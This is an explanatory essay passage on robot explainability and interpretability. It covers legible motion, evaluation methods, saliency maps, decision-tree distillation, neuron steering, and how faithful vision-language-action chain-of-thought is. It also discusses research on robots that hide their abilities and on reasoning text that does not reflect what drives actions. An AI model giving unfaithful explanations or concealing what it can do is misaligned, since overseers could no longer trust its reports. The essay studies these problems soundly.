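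In this model, bowing the path further outwards always makes the right-hand cup more likely, because the only alternative is the cup on the left. Real observers can think of other explanations, such as a fault or a third object. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that exaggeration helped novice users in experiments up to a point, beyond which they became confused and less confident about what the robot was doing. Their planner therefore limits how far a path can depart from the expected one.

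The method also needs a cost function that reflects what each observer expects, and Dragan and Srinivasa call finding those expectations a key challenge. A policy trained on people's ordinary reaches will tend to copy them, and demonstrators who had no audience had no reason to exaggerate. Developers who want legible motion therefore probably have to demonstrate it deliberately or reward it in training.

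### Making tea with a robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested these ideas with 18 people who prepared tea orders alongside a two-armed robot. While the robot fetched one of four coloured cups, the participant had to infer which cup it was reaching for in order to collect ingredients from bins of the same colour. In the order used as the main test, the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot.

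Everyone worked with three versions of the robot. One moved predictably and one legibly. The third used *functional* motion, which reaches the goal without collisions but may twist and turn on the way. The researchers measured how long people took, after the robot started moving, to name the right colour or reach for the right ingredients.

Legible motion reduced this time by a third compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. Functional motion was by far the slowest. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, because a direct reach already made the goal clear.

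The benefit for the whole task was less certain. Fifteen people finished the test order sooner with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Some of them guessed the cup early and then hesitated, looking back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall.

The researchers generated several functional movements and used the least legible one in the comparison, so the experiment shows how illegible functional motion can be rather than how illegible it usually is. They also made all the movements last equally long, so the legible robot took no extra time to follow its longer path. A wheelchair arm with a speed limit near the user's face would need extra time.

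One participant noticed that the cups always came in the same sequence. After that, he identified the right cup almost immediately, even when the robot used the twisting functional motion, because he was relying on the sequence instead of the robot's movements.

The questionnaires showed a problem with asking people how well they understand a robot. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, and some called it direct or efficient, although it was neither. In a follow-up, 16 people online first imagined the movement they expected, then watched both, and chose the predictable one about 70% of the time. People who find a movement easy to work with seem to come to believe they would have expected it. Others read intentions into the functional motion, and one participant said the robot "tricked me".

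### Explanations, and how to test them

Motion can show which cup the arm is reaching for but usually not why. To explain why, designers add words, pictures or other signals. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, by Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, describes visual, auditory and touch-based ways for a robot to convey what it has learned. For example, a screen might highlight the places the robot has learned to reach. Robots can also point, gesture or flash a light.

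The need to understand a robot is greatest when it learns, since the person who taught it may be wrong about what it learned. Suppose a carer shows a robot arm twenty times how to lift a mug by its handle. She thinks she has taught it to use handles, but every handle in her demonstrations faced right, and the arm has learned to close its fingers on the right-hand side of the mug. Habibian and colleagues describe this kind of gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. A good explanation would show her the gap before the arm has to lift a mug whose handle faces left.

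*A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues) collects ways to find out whether an explanation has worked. In *forward simulation*, people see a new situation and predict what the robot will do. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see what the robot did and say what would have to change for it to do something else. Both tests have right answers, whereas questionnaires ask whether people found an explanation useful or feel that they understand the robot. The tea experiment shows that such feelings can easily mislead.

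A forward test for the wheelchair arm might show the user photographs of ten table settings and ask her to point to the cup she expects the arm to take. In a counterfactual test, she would rearrange one of the tables so that the arm takes the other cup. If she believes the arm picks the nearest cup when it picks the largest, she will move the wrong things.

Some recent experiments mainly measure people's reported feelings. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) tested a mobile robot that used a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to explain its route through a space with people in it. Among 30 students and staff, reported understanding rose by 23.3% and reported trust by 16.7% when the robot gave explanations, and two-thirds agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026),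 people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more, whether it described only the obstacles or its navigation as well. However, someone who likes robots may rate both the robot and its explanations highly, and people can be satisfied with a false explanation.

A harder test of understanding is predicting whether a robot will succeed. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gave people several kinds of information about robots controlled by large general-purpose models and asked them to predict success or failure. Only an estimated success rate for the task significantly improved their predictions, to 61.9% accuracy. This is modest, since guessing would be right half the time if successes and failures were equally common. Still, it suggests that a user may gain more from learning that the arm drops 45% of soft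 cups than from learning how the arm works.

People also differed in how they used the information. Eighteen participants said they trusted the estimates, while 11 were sceptical of them. Nineteen said the robot's results on other tasks helped only if those tasks were similar enough. For example, a robot's record with china mugs doesn't help much when it has to handle a paper cup.

*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites work by Yuan and colleagues as evidence that a robot's explanations may improve neither people's understanding nor their decisions. It also cites work by Kerzel and colleagues in which explanations at several levels did improve comprehension. It is therefore useful to compare particular explanations by testing them on the people who will rely on them.

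Researchers can avoid mistaking confidence for understanding by measuring both. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), each participant watched ten short videos of a robot moving near people. After each video, they chose what the robot would do next from options such as turning left, stopping or letting a pedestrian go first. They then rated their confidence in their answer and their trust in the robot to move safely, each from 1 to 7. This design lets researchers identify signals that make people more confident but no more accurate, which they would judge successful from the ratings alone.

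Practice with feedback may teach people more than a finished explanation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a teaching loop in which people watch a robot's behaviour, such as how strongly it avoids mud, and then predict its route in a new environment. One group only makes predictions, another also explains the behaviour in its own words, and a third works with erroneous examples. The approach would suit the wheelchair arm, because its user could spend ten minutes predicting which empty cup it will take before she trusts it with a full one.

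Catching a robot's mistake in progress requires more than predicting what it will do. A user may know that the arm usually takes the blue mug and still not notice that its fingers are closing too high. To test whether explanations help, a team could stage both good and bad grasps and count how often users stop each kind. Both counts are needed because an explanation that only made users nervous could lead them to stop more bad grasps, but they would stop more good ones too.

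### When an explanation makes people trust the wrong action

Designers often justify explanations by saying they raise trust, which is a good reason when people trust a robot too little. According to Wachowiak and colleagues, users tend to start with low trust in physical robots and gain it with experience, so an explanation could help a nervous user through the first few days.

But explanations should sometimes lower trust. Wachowiak and colleagues give the example of a system that makes a correct decision for the wrong reasons. If the arm takes the right mug but reports that it chose the one nearest the window, its user learns that it will probably fail when she moves the mug. An explanation that increased her trust would be a bad one, even if it were clear and polite.

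The argument also breaks down when an explanation makes people accept good and bad actions alike. Suppose the arm attempts 100 fetches and would spill 20 of the drinks unless the user stopped it. A spill costs her 10 and steering by hand costs her 2, as in the earlier calculation about soft cups. She decides each time whether to let the arm finish, and steers by hand if she stops it. The figures for her decisions are invented:

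| Explanation | Good fetches she allows (of 80) | Bad fetches she allows (of 20) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 6 | 152 |
| Fluent and reassuring | 72 | 16 | 184 |
| Shows when the arm is unsure | 68 | 2 | 80 |

The reassuring explanation raises her reliance from 54 fetches to 88 but leaves her worse off than no explanation. If the team measured only trust or reliance, it would choose this version. The explanation that shows doubt gives her the smallest loss, although she lets the arm finish only 70 fetches. An explanation is useful here to the extent that it makes her respond differently to good and bad fetches, which is also the standard for calibrated trust.

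Defenders of explanations can reply that the last row answers the objection, because designers can make explanations that expose doubt rather than reassure. Habibian and colleagues describe how a robot learning to assemble a chair can do this by showing its teacher two possible movements. It picks up the leg correctly in both, but carries it to a different place in each. The teacher can see that the robot has learned the grasp but is unsure where the leg goes. On the wheelchair arm, the amber light for soft cups would serve the same purpose.

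The reply refutes the claim that explanations are bound to produce blind trust. But it doesn't support the original argument, because explanations that show uncertainty are good for a different reason and may well reduce trust. They also work only if the arm's reported uncertainty matches its actual failures. If the arm reports uncertainty at every second cup, for example, its user will learn to ignore the reports.

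An explanation must also be faithful, meaning it reports what caused the action. A language model attached to the arm could produce a sensible sentence about the mug's handle even if the policy had never used the handle. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that neither users' opinions nor the team's performance can establish faithfulness, so someone has to compare the explanation with the policy itself.

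### When a robot does better by revealing less

Even a truthful signal can do more harm than good. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) proved in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* that a robot which shares all of a person's goals should sometimes hide what it can do. They call a robot "transparent" if its actions reveal its hidden state, whether or not anyone can inspect its software, and "opaque" if its actions leave the person with the same belief about it whatever that state is.

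The proof treats the collaboration as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward and both know what earns it. The robot has a fixed type, such as "capable" or "confused". It knows its type, while the person knows only how common each type is. They act at the same time, and the person then updates her belief about the robot's type based on what it did. When the robot plans, it assumes that she will choose the best action given her belief.

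If s is the state of the task, b the person's belief and r(s) the immediate reward, the best achievable value is

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σᵢ b(θᵢ) × V(next state and belief if the robot is type θᵢ)

The sum runs over the robot's possible types, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is. The maximum is over her action and an action for each type of robot. Because her belief is part of the state, the equation accounts for what she will learn from the robot's movement as well as how far the movement advances the task.

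In the paper's example, a person and a robot move a shared position along a line from 0 to 2. Ending at 0 earns 1 point, ending at 2 earns 2 points, and ending anywhere else earns nothing. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. At each step, the person can move the position by 0.2 in either direction or leave it alone. A capable robot can add or subtract 0.1, but a confused robot can only subtract 0.1. The person believes there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

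The best plan is for everyone to go left, which secures 1 point, even if the robot is capable and could have helped to reach the larger reward. Going right with a capable robot would barely reach the far end, since 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.1, and only if both move right from the first step, before she knows which robot she has.

This result depends on how fast she learns. If one step were enough to identify the robot, she could move right once and turn back if the robot went left, and she and a confused robot would still reach 0 in time. Her expected score would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so a revealing robot would be better. But with only four steps, even a capable pair would get no further than 1.8, and the information would be useless. Simulations by Sagheb and colleagues show more generally that opacity is more often optimal when the interaction is short or the person learns slowly.

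They then tested the idea on people. Thirty online participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time, while passing another car, turning or parking. These participants scored significantly higher overall with the opaque partner than with the transparent one, and did not clearly prefer either. Thirteen other people built towers of blocks with a real robot arm, which could lift either every block or only the small ones. They correctly identified which blocks the robot could lift 75% of the time when it was transparent. When it was opaque, they were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet they again scored higher with the opaque robot and liked the two about equally.

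The tower experiment may be better evidence for predictability than for secrecy. The opaque robot picked the same block whatever its ability, so people could anticipate its choice without knowing what it was capable of. The scoring favoured predictability, because a pair gained half a point for choosing matching blocks and lost half a point otherwise. The transparent robot was also at a disadvantage because its planner gave it a bonus for revealing its ability even when that lost the team points. A robot that revealed its ability only when this helped the team might have done as well as the opaque one.

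This also explains why revealing motion worked better in the tea experiment. Participants could not choose the right ingredients without knowing the robot's goal, and the equal durations meant that revealing it took no extra time. In the tower experiment, people could do well without knowing the robot's ability, and the robot had to give up good moves to show it.

The game leaves out anything that happens after its last step. In the example on the line, the person ends up certain that the robot is confused even when it is capable. This false belief does her no harm because she never interacts with the robot again. But a wheelchair user relies on her robotic arm every day. If it hid the fact that it can handle glass, she might steer it manually for every glass for years.

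The case for opacity is therefore strongest in brief encounters, such as when a visitor steps round a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. She needs to know which way it will go but doesn't need to see what it can lift. During practice with empty cups, the wheelchair arm could show its user what it can and can't grip. It could then bring every drink to her mouth along the same path.

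## What can be seen inside a learned policy

Suppose a wheelchair-mounted robot arm reports that it slowed down because the cup looked soft. Checking that explanation means looking inside the learned policy that moved the arm. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, but most show less than they seem to.

### Why readable numbers don't make a readable policy

Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight in it. The trouble is that a network often spreads a concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Suppose two neurons in the arm's policy respond to cups like this:

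| Cup | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid and cold | 0 | 0 |
| Soft and cold | 1 | 1 |
| Rigid and hot | 1 | −1 |
| Soft and hot | 2 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for a soft beaker of cold water and a china mug of hot tea, so an engineer who watches only that neuron can't tell them apart. With both neurons, the engineer can, because their average is 1 for soft cups and 0 for rigid ones, and half the difference between them is 1 for hot cups and 0 for cold ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) explains that networks often represent a concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values. A large policy has a huge number of possible combinations, and engineers don't know in advance which ones represent a concept.

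A policy also contains no statement of its goal. Imitation learning copies the demonstrator's movements without recording their purpose. If the demonstrator always fetched a blue mug, and it always stood nearest the window, a policy that fetches blue things and a policy that fetches whatever is nearest the window fit the data equally well. In reinforcement learning, someone does write down a reward, but it is used only to train the policy toward behavior that earns it, and the finished policy doesn't contain it.

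Finally, the policy's behaviour depends on data that nobody has examined in full. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how people take part in training, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) warn that developers can't clean very large training sets, which raises the risk of bias and unwanted behaviour. Kube and colleagues add that a foundation model may work as one general mechanism or as a collection of mechanisms, each suited to its own context. If the arm's policy is such a collection, a hundred successful fetches with mugs are weak evidence that it can fetch beakers.

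### Why, what and where

People want to know different things about a policy. After a spill, the user wants to know why the arm squeezed the beaker so hard. A care home considering buying twenty arms wants to know how the policy generally handles cups. A safety inspector wants to know where the policy will fail.

An answer to one of these questions rarely answers the others. If the arm squeezed the beaker because the policy mistook it for a mug, that explains the spill but doesn't show how the arm handles glass. Care home staff could watch a thousand ordinary fetches and form an accurate picture of how the policy usually behaves, but never see what happens when low winter sun blinds the camera. Predicting failures is hardest because it often involves situations nobody has recorded.

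Retzlaff and colleagues recommend different explanations at different stages. Developers can use decision trees and other readable models. Experts deciding whether a robot is ready need summaries of its whole policy, while users need quick, simple signals that don't distract them from the task.

### Heat maps over the camera image

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make it is to blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and measure the change:

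Saliency of a patch = |output for the original image − output with that patch blurred|

Repeating this for every patch produces a heat map. Other versions calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or cover whole objects with the background colour.

If a saliency map lights up on the handle of a mug whenever a robot arm reaches for it, an engineer may conclude that the policy has learned to use handles. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested such conclusions on networks that play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A network's saliency map lit up around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at gaps. The researchers then shifted the bricks sideways. If the network aimed at gaps, the bright area should have followed the gap, but it grew weaker when the gap moved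 left and stronger when the gap moved right.

Their experiment with Amidar, a maze game, is even more worrying for users of heat maps. The on-screen score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. The researchers held the score constant, made it count down, reset it at intervals and replaced it with random numbers. These changes damaged the network's play to different degrees, yet the brightness of the score stayed much the same. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how. In a third test, the researchers measured whether nearby enemies were brighter than distant ones, as they had seemed to be on the maps, and found no substantial relationship between distance and brightness.

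Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about network behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only three of the claims came with additional or more direct evidence. They concluded that the maps can help form hypotheses but can't confirm them.

Blurring a patch creates an image unlike any in the network's training data, so the response may reveal little about how the network normally works. Moving the actual mug is a better test. An engineer who suspects that the arm uses handles could turn the handle round, or use a mug without one, and see whether the grasp changes.

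These results come from small networks and simple games, so they don't show how reliable saliency maps are for current robot models. Retzlaff and colleagues still list the maps among the explanations for users, and Xiao and colleagues list them among the common techniques of explainable reinforcement learning. Anyone who uses them should follow up with the kind of experiment that Atrey and colleagues ran.

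### Showing only the moments that matter

A saliency map covers only one image at a time. Watching a policy work for hours could show what it does in general, but most of that time would be uninformative. Two methods from 2018 select the moments worth watching.

Amir and Amir's method scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

Importance of a state = value of the best action − value of the worst action

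The values are the policy's estimates of future reward, as in Q-learning. Suppose the wheelchair arm is carrying a mug through empty space. The best movement has an estimated value of 0.95 and the worst 0.93, so the importance is 0.02. When the fingers are about to close on the mug, the values might be 0.90 and 0.20, which gives an importance of 0.70. A short video of the most important states would show grasps, near misses and the approach to the user's mouth, and leave out the movement through empty space. The most important states may all look alike, so a variant of the method also selects for variety.

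Huang and colleagues looked for critical states, in which a few actions are much better than the rest. They proposed showing people what the policy does in those states so they can judge when to rely on it and when to take over.

Both methods are good for comparing policies and for spotting a bad habit at an important moment. But they use the policy's own estimates to decide which states are important. Suppose the arm has never handled a collapsible cup, and its estimates are 0.90 for a gentle grip and 0.88 for a hard one. The importance is the difference, 0.02, so the summary leaves out the state in which the arm will crush the cup. Summaries are therefore more useful for learning what a policy usually does than for predicting where it will fail.

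They are also harder to make for many current robots. A policy that only imitates demonstrations has no estimates of future reward, so developers have to train a separate network to supply them or look for states in which the policy strongly prefers one action. But a strong preference can simply mean that all the demonstrators did the same thing.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. For the arm, it might test whether the cup is less than 7 centimetres wide, then whether the cup bends when touched, and choose a grip based on the results. People can follow every step, and software can check the whole tree for dangerous branches.

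VIPER, a method that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, turns a trained network into a decision tree. The network first performs the task while VIPER records what it does in each state. VIPER then fits a tree to these examples and lets the tree perform the task. The tree makes mistakes and reaches new states, so VIPER records what the network would have done there, adds those actions to the data and fits another tree. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would harm performance more.

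The copying works well in small problems. In the game Pong, a tree could match the network it copied when given the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles instead of raw images. With a robot arm, small disagreements can compound, as errors do in behavioural cloning. If a tree agrees with the network 99% of the time and a fetch takes 100 decisions, the chance that the two agree throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most disagreements will be harmless, and VIPER's weighting helps to avoid the serious ones, but a tree that nearly always agrees with the network can still spill more drinks. Adding branches makes the copy more accurate, but a tree with too many branches is impossible to read.

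The inputs need to be readable too. A branch that tests whether pixel 40,312 is darker than 0.3 doesn't help people understand the policy. A test of how wide the cup is makes sense to them, but another neural network usually has to measure that width from the camera image.

If the manufacturer installs the tree as the arm's policy, an inspector can read from it exactly what the arm will do with each set of measurements. If the manufacturer instead installs the network and publishes the tree as an explanation, the tree only approximates the policy and may be wrong in the rare cases the inspector most needs to know about.

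### Reading and steering the inside of a robot model

Decision trees are not a realistic substitute for vision-language-action models, so researchers have begun to examine the models' internal activity instead. Häon and colleagues used the fact that these models grow out of models that were trained on words and images. Many layers in such a network contain a block whose output is a weighted sum:

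Block output = Σ (activation of neuron i × value vector of neuron i)

The activations change with every image and instruction, but the value vectors are fixed. Each value vector makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely, so the researchers could list the 30 words it boosts most. For one vector in an image-and-text model, these included "mouse" and "keyboard". The researchers counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its 30 words followed a pattern. Meaningful vectors were about as common after robot training as before it, even though the trained model outputs only movements.

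To test whether these concepts affect movement, the team chose groups of neurons whose words related to speed or height and held their activations at a fixed value while the model ran. In simulation, activating the "fast" groups made the gripper move about 28% further on average than activating the "slow" groups.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm that moved soft toys. Activating the "low" group of neurons produced the lowest paths and had a stronger effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. Activating random neurons made little difference. But the "high" group did not clearly raise the path, and the "fast" group did not clearly increase the speed. In the speed test, the team calculated the movements each version of the model would make, but the arm carried out only those of the unmodified model. The test therefore shows that the model planned slower movements, but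 not whether the arm would have completed the job with them.

This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed something inside the model and the movement changed in the expected direction. But it is still far from explaining a particular spill. Häon and colleagues point out that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". The meaning of a vector can also shift between models and tasks, and all the researchers' tests involved picking things up and putting them down.

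Attention heads are the components of a model that pass information between parts of the input. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that looks for the heads that matter for a new task and retrains only those. This is a practical use of interpretability, even if nobody can say in words what each head does.

Finding a fact inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers often look for facts with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the model's activity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover the model's grounding, the connection between the instruction and the scene, more than 99% of the time. It concludes that the model's failures arise later, in the part that produces the action. Similarly, a probe might show that the wheelchair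 arm's policy encodes which mug the user asked for, even when the arm reaches for the other one.

The study also notes that the usual tool for separating mixed concepts, the sparse autoencoder, gives each model its own set of features. The labels an inspector learns for one manufacturer's model therefore can't be used on another's. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites work by Grant and colleagues on five models, which found that averaging a model's activity across the different parts of its input destroyed information that the actions depended on, even though the averaged version could be reconstructed accurately. A summary of a model's activity can thus look faithful by a standard measure and still omit information that the robot's actions depend on.

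*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* uses activation patching to study how two recent models process changes in wording. In patching, researchers run a model twice, copy some internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For the wheelchair arm, they could record the activity for "bring the blue mug" and insert pieces of it while the instruction is "bring the red mug". If inserting one piece sends the arm to the blue mug, that piece carries the information about which mug to bring. Patching comes closer to explaining why the arm chose an action, but it requires an expert with full access to the model, and each experiment covers only the situations the expert tries.

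### When a robot writes down its reasons

A model that writes its reasoning in ordinary language seems to make this work unnecessary. Embodied chain-of-thought, which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a vision-language-action model to write a plan, the current step and the positions of relevant objects before it outputs a movement. They intended the writing to improve the movements as well as explain them, and in their tests it raised success rates on unfamiliar tasks.

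If a model performs better when it writes out its reasoning, that doesn't prove the text gives the real reasons for its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced it. In the paper's example, a self-driving car writes that a fallen tree blocks its lane, that the next lane is clear and that it will therefore change lanes. If the text is faithful, the car should go straight on when the tree is removed from the image.

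They also separate two standards of faithfulness. *Behavioural* faithfulness means that the observation, the reasoning and the action are consistent with one another. *Mechanistic* faithfulness means that the action depends on the text. If researchers overwrite the final decision in the text with a different one, z′, a mechanistically faithful policy satisfies

P(action | image, decision overwritten with z′) = P(action | z′)

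so the image can't affect the action except through the text. For example, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car turn right. Taken literally, this is too strict for a robot arm. "Close the fingers round the blue mug" doesn't specify the mug's position to the millimetre, so the arm has to keep using the camera. A more practical standard is that changing a relevant statement in the text should change the movement in the direction stated.

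Consistency alone is not enough for either version. Foutter and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, a mechanistically faithful policy always produces consistent reasoning, but a policy can produce consistent reasoning while computing the action some other way. If the wheelchair arm writes "the mug is on the left, so I will reach left" and then reaches left, the text might have caused the movement, or the same image might have produced both.

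Researchers now use several tests to try to tell these cases apart. *Fast ECoT* (2025), a method for speeding up embodied chain-of-thought, interrupts the model after some of its reasoning steps, forces it to act at once, and measures how much that action differs from the one it would have chosen after finishing. A large difference suggests that the remaining steps matter. The difference was notably small when the model had written no reasoning, which suggests that it could reach a fairly similar action without any. *Fast ECoT* suggests that this is because the model was adapted from one that had learned to act without reasoning. Scores were also lower in a version that lets the text lag behind the movement. The measure detects whether more text changes the action, but not whether the change fits the content of the text.

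Foutter and colleagues studied the effect of further training a driving model with rewards for accurate driving. An annotator compared the model's reasoning on 200 samples before and after this training. The driving often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The team then trained a model with rewards for both accurate driving and consistent reasoning. Its reasoning scored 4% and 18% higher for faithfulness than that of two models trained in other ways, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to edited scenes with rare events. The response to edited scenes is the more convincing result because it tests whether behaviour changes with the stated reason.

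The most direct recent evidence comes from correcting the reasoning text. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to estimate how likely a robot model's reasoning is to be correct while the model is still writing it. When the estimate is low, the system steers the model towards words more likely to lead to correct reasoning. The robot model's weights stay the same, so any change in movement has to come from the text.

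They tried this on two models. Alpamayo 1.5 drives a simulated car, and DeepThinkVLA controls a simulated robot arm:

| | Driving model | Robot-arm model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning before | 76% | 69% of claims about whether it holds an object |
| Correct reasoning after | 90% | 90% of those claims |
| Effect on the task | 30% fewer collisions in difficult scenes | Success largely unchanged |

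In one driving scene, the model generated text saying the car should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With the corrected text, the car slowed towards a stop. In one robot-arm scene, the model generated text saying the arm was already holding a packet of cream cheese when the arm was still approaching it. Correcting the text hardly changed the planned movement.

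The driving result may be overstated, because the researchers chose difficult scenes in which the unaided model had strayed far from the recorded route, and some of those would have gone better on a second attempt anyway. However, the same luck would have helped a version that wrote four lines of reasoning and used the one with the highest estimate, and the new method beat that version too. A language model judged whether the reasoning was correct, and another partly checked its judgments. With only one model of each kind, we can't conclude that text matters for driving but not for grasping.

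An arm's actions can also depend on some parts of the reasoning text and not others. Karnik and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, which deliberately corrupted DeepThinkVLA's reasoning. The model's actions were sensitive to which objects the text named but not to spatial words or the order of the steps. If such a model controlled the wheelchair arm, the word "mug" in its reasoning might indicate what the arm will do, while "to the left of the teapot" might not.

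Even when the text determines the plan, the robot's movement may not follow that plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap. According to Karnik and colleagues, its remedy is to compare several candidate movements and pick one that follows the plan. The text then affects the movement even if the network that proposes the candidates does not use it, because a different plan would lead to a different choice.

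A manufacturer could run a simple test before it lets the wheelchair arm display its reasoning. Engineers would replace "the cup is soft" with "the cup is rigid" in that reasoning, keep the camera image the same and measure the grip. If the grip doesn't change, the sentence is not the reason for the grip, and the display would mislead a user who relied on it.

Some newer models reason in latent form, as internal numbers instead of sentences, which can be quicker. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several such models from 2025 and 2026, including one designed to make its latent plans expressible in words. People could then read the plans, but they would have to test whether the translation is faithful.

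### Readable rules around an opaque policy

Designers can also leave the network unread and write explicit rules for what it may do. Xiao and colleagues' simulated clinic robot, which carries supplies on a four-by-four grid, is an example. They write its rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its main symbols are □ (always), ◇ (eventually) and ○ (at the next step), along with the usual ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and → (implies). The robot's task is

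□◇(Equip ∧ ◇((a ∨ c) ∧ ◇Chrg)) ∧ □¬S

This means that the robot must keep going to the equipment room, then to treatment room a or c, then to the charging station, and must never enter the storage room S. A second rule covers a bin into which patients sometimes throw hazardous medical waste:

□(Waste → ○FD)

Whenever there is hazardous waste, the robot must go to the front desk, FD, where it can dispose of the waste safely.

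Software converts the formulas into an automaton, a set of states that tracks how far the task has progressed and whether the robot has broken a rule. During training, the system combines the robot's position with the automaton's state and rewards progress that the formulas allow. A neural network learns to use its recent observations to choose which way to move.

Anyone who knows the symbols can check these rules, and checking them is worthwhile. By the paper's own definition, ○FD means that the robot is at the front desk exactly one step later, which is possible only from a neighbouring square. The accompanying text describes something more sensible, that the robot should interrupt its other work and go straight there. A formula closer to that meaning is

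□(Waste → (¬(Equip ∨ a ∨ c ∨ Chrg) U FD))

where U means "until", so the robot may not visit any of its usual stops until it has reached the desk. An engineer can find and fix this kind of mistake by reading. If a network had learned the same mistake from data, someone would have had to catch the robot making it.

Xiao and colleagues also try a version in which disposing of the waste is desirable but not compulsory. The robot loses 0.1 points for every move, and an extra 0.01 for every move while the waste is waiting. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, going to the desk at once is worthwhile only if it saves more than ten moves of delay for each extra move it requires. The robot will therefore often finish something else first, such as recharging in the paper's example. A clinic manager can see this priority in the numbers and object to it.

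But the network that chooses each move is still opaque, and the rules cover only what somebody thought to include. For example, nothing in the formulas stops the robot from blocking a doorway. Xiao and colleagues say that their approach guarantees that the robot follows the compulsory rules, but the simulated robot moves in an unintended direction 10% of the time. If it passes an open door to the storage room, one slip could break the rule regardless of what the network has learned.

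Rules are more dependable when they also operate outside the network. Retzlaff and colleagues mention shields, which stand between a policy and the robot and block unsafe actions. A shield could limit the wheelchair arm to 5 centimetres per second within 20 centimetres of the user's face, even if the network commanded a faster movement. The shield would still need the position of her face, and if a neural network finds the face in the camera image, the rule is readable but depends on an opaque measurement. A distance sensor on the gripper would be easier to check.

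### Should the whole policy be readable?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, simple models often do as well as complicated ones.

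Her first argument holds up well for robots. The heat maps of Atrey and colleagues, the published tree that differs from the installed network, and the robot arm's own text, which can be corrected with little effect on the arm's movements, are all explanations that can misrepresent the policy. Her second argument is harder to apply. A camera supplies millions of pixel values, none of which means anything alone, and Xiao and colleagues describe a common trade-off in which readable models may fail to capture complicated patterns in such data. Kube and colleagues describe classical controllers, which engineers can read, as inflexible.

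A less accurate readable controller can be the better choice if it is clear in advance what it can't do. Suppose a spill has a loss of 10 and steering by hand a loss of 2, as before. If a readable controller handles 80 of 100 cups without a spill and declines the other 20, which the user fetches by steering by hand, the total loss is 20 × 2 = 40. A network that attempts all 100 and spills 10 has a loss of 100, although it succeeds more often. The network's loss is lower than the readable controller's only if it succeeds more than 96% of the time.

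The readable controller is better in this comparison because its limits are known, but testing can also reveal a controller's limits. If the manufacturer tests the network on hundreds of cups and finds that nearly all its failures involve soft plastic, a rule that makes the arm decline soft plastic cups would bring much of the same benefit. Testing can't cover every kitchen, and even a readable controller can fail in ways its engineers didn't foresee, such as when the camera misses a clear glass.

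For the wheelchair arm, combining a network with written rules makes more sense than using either alone. Engineers have struggled to write rules for recognising a cup in a cluttered kitchen and adjusting the fingers around it, so a network is a reasonable choice for those tasks. The speed limit near the user's face, the maximum grip force and the list of cups that the arm should not handle are simple enough to write as rules. A manufacturer that used a network for these too would need to show that it prevents more injuries than the rules do.

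## Whether the human keeps ultimate control

Xiao and colleagues rate shared autonomy high on trust partly because people "retain ultimate control". When a wheelchair user's robot arm is about to do something wrong, she has that control only if four conditions hold:

- the system lets her override the arm
- she notices that something is wrong
- she can choose something better
- she can act in time, and her action leaves the arm in a safe state.

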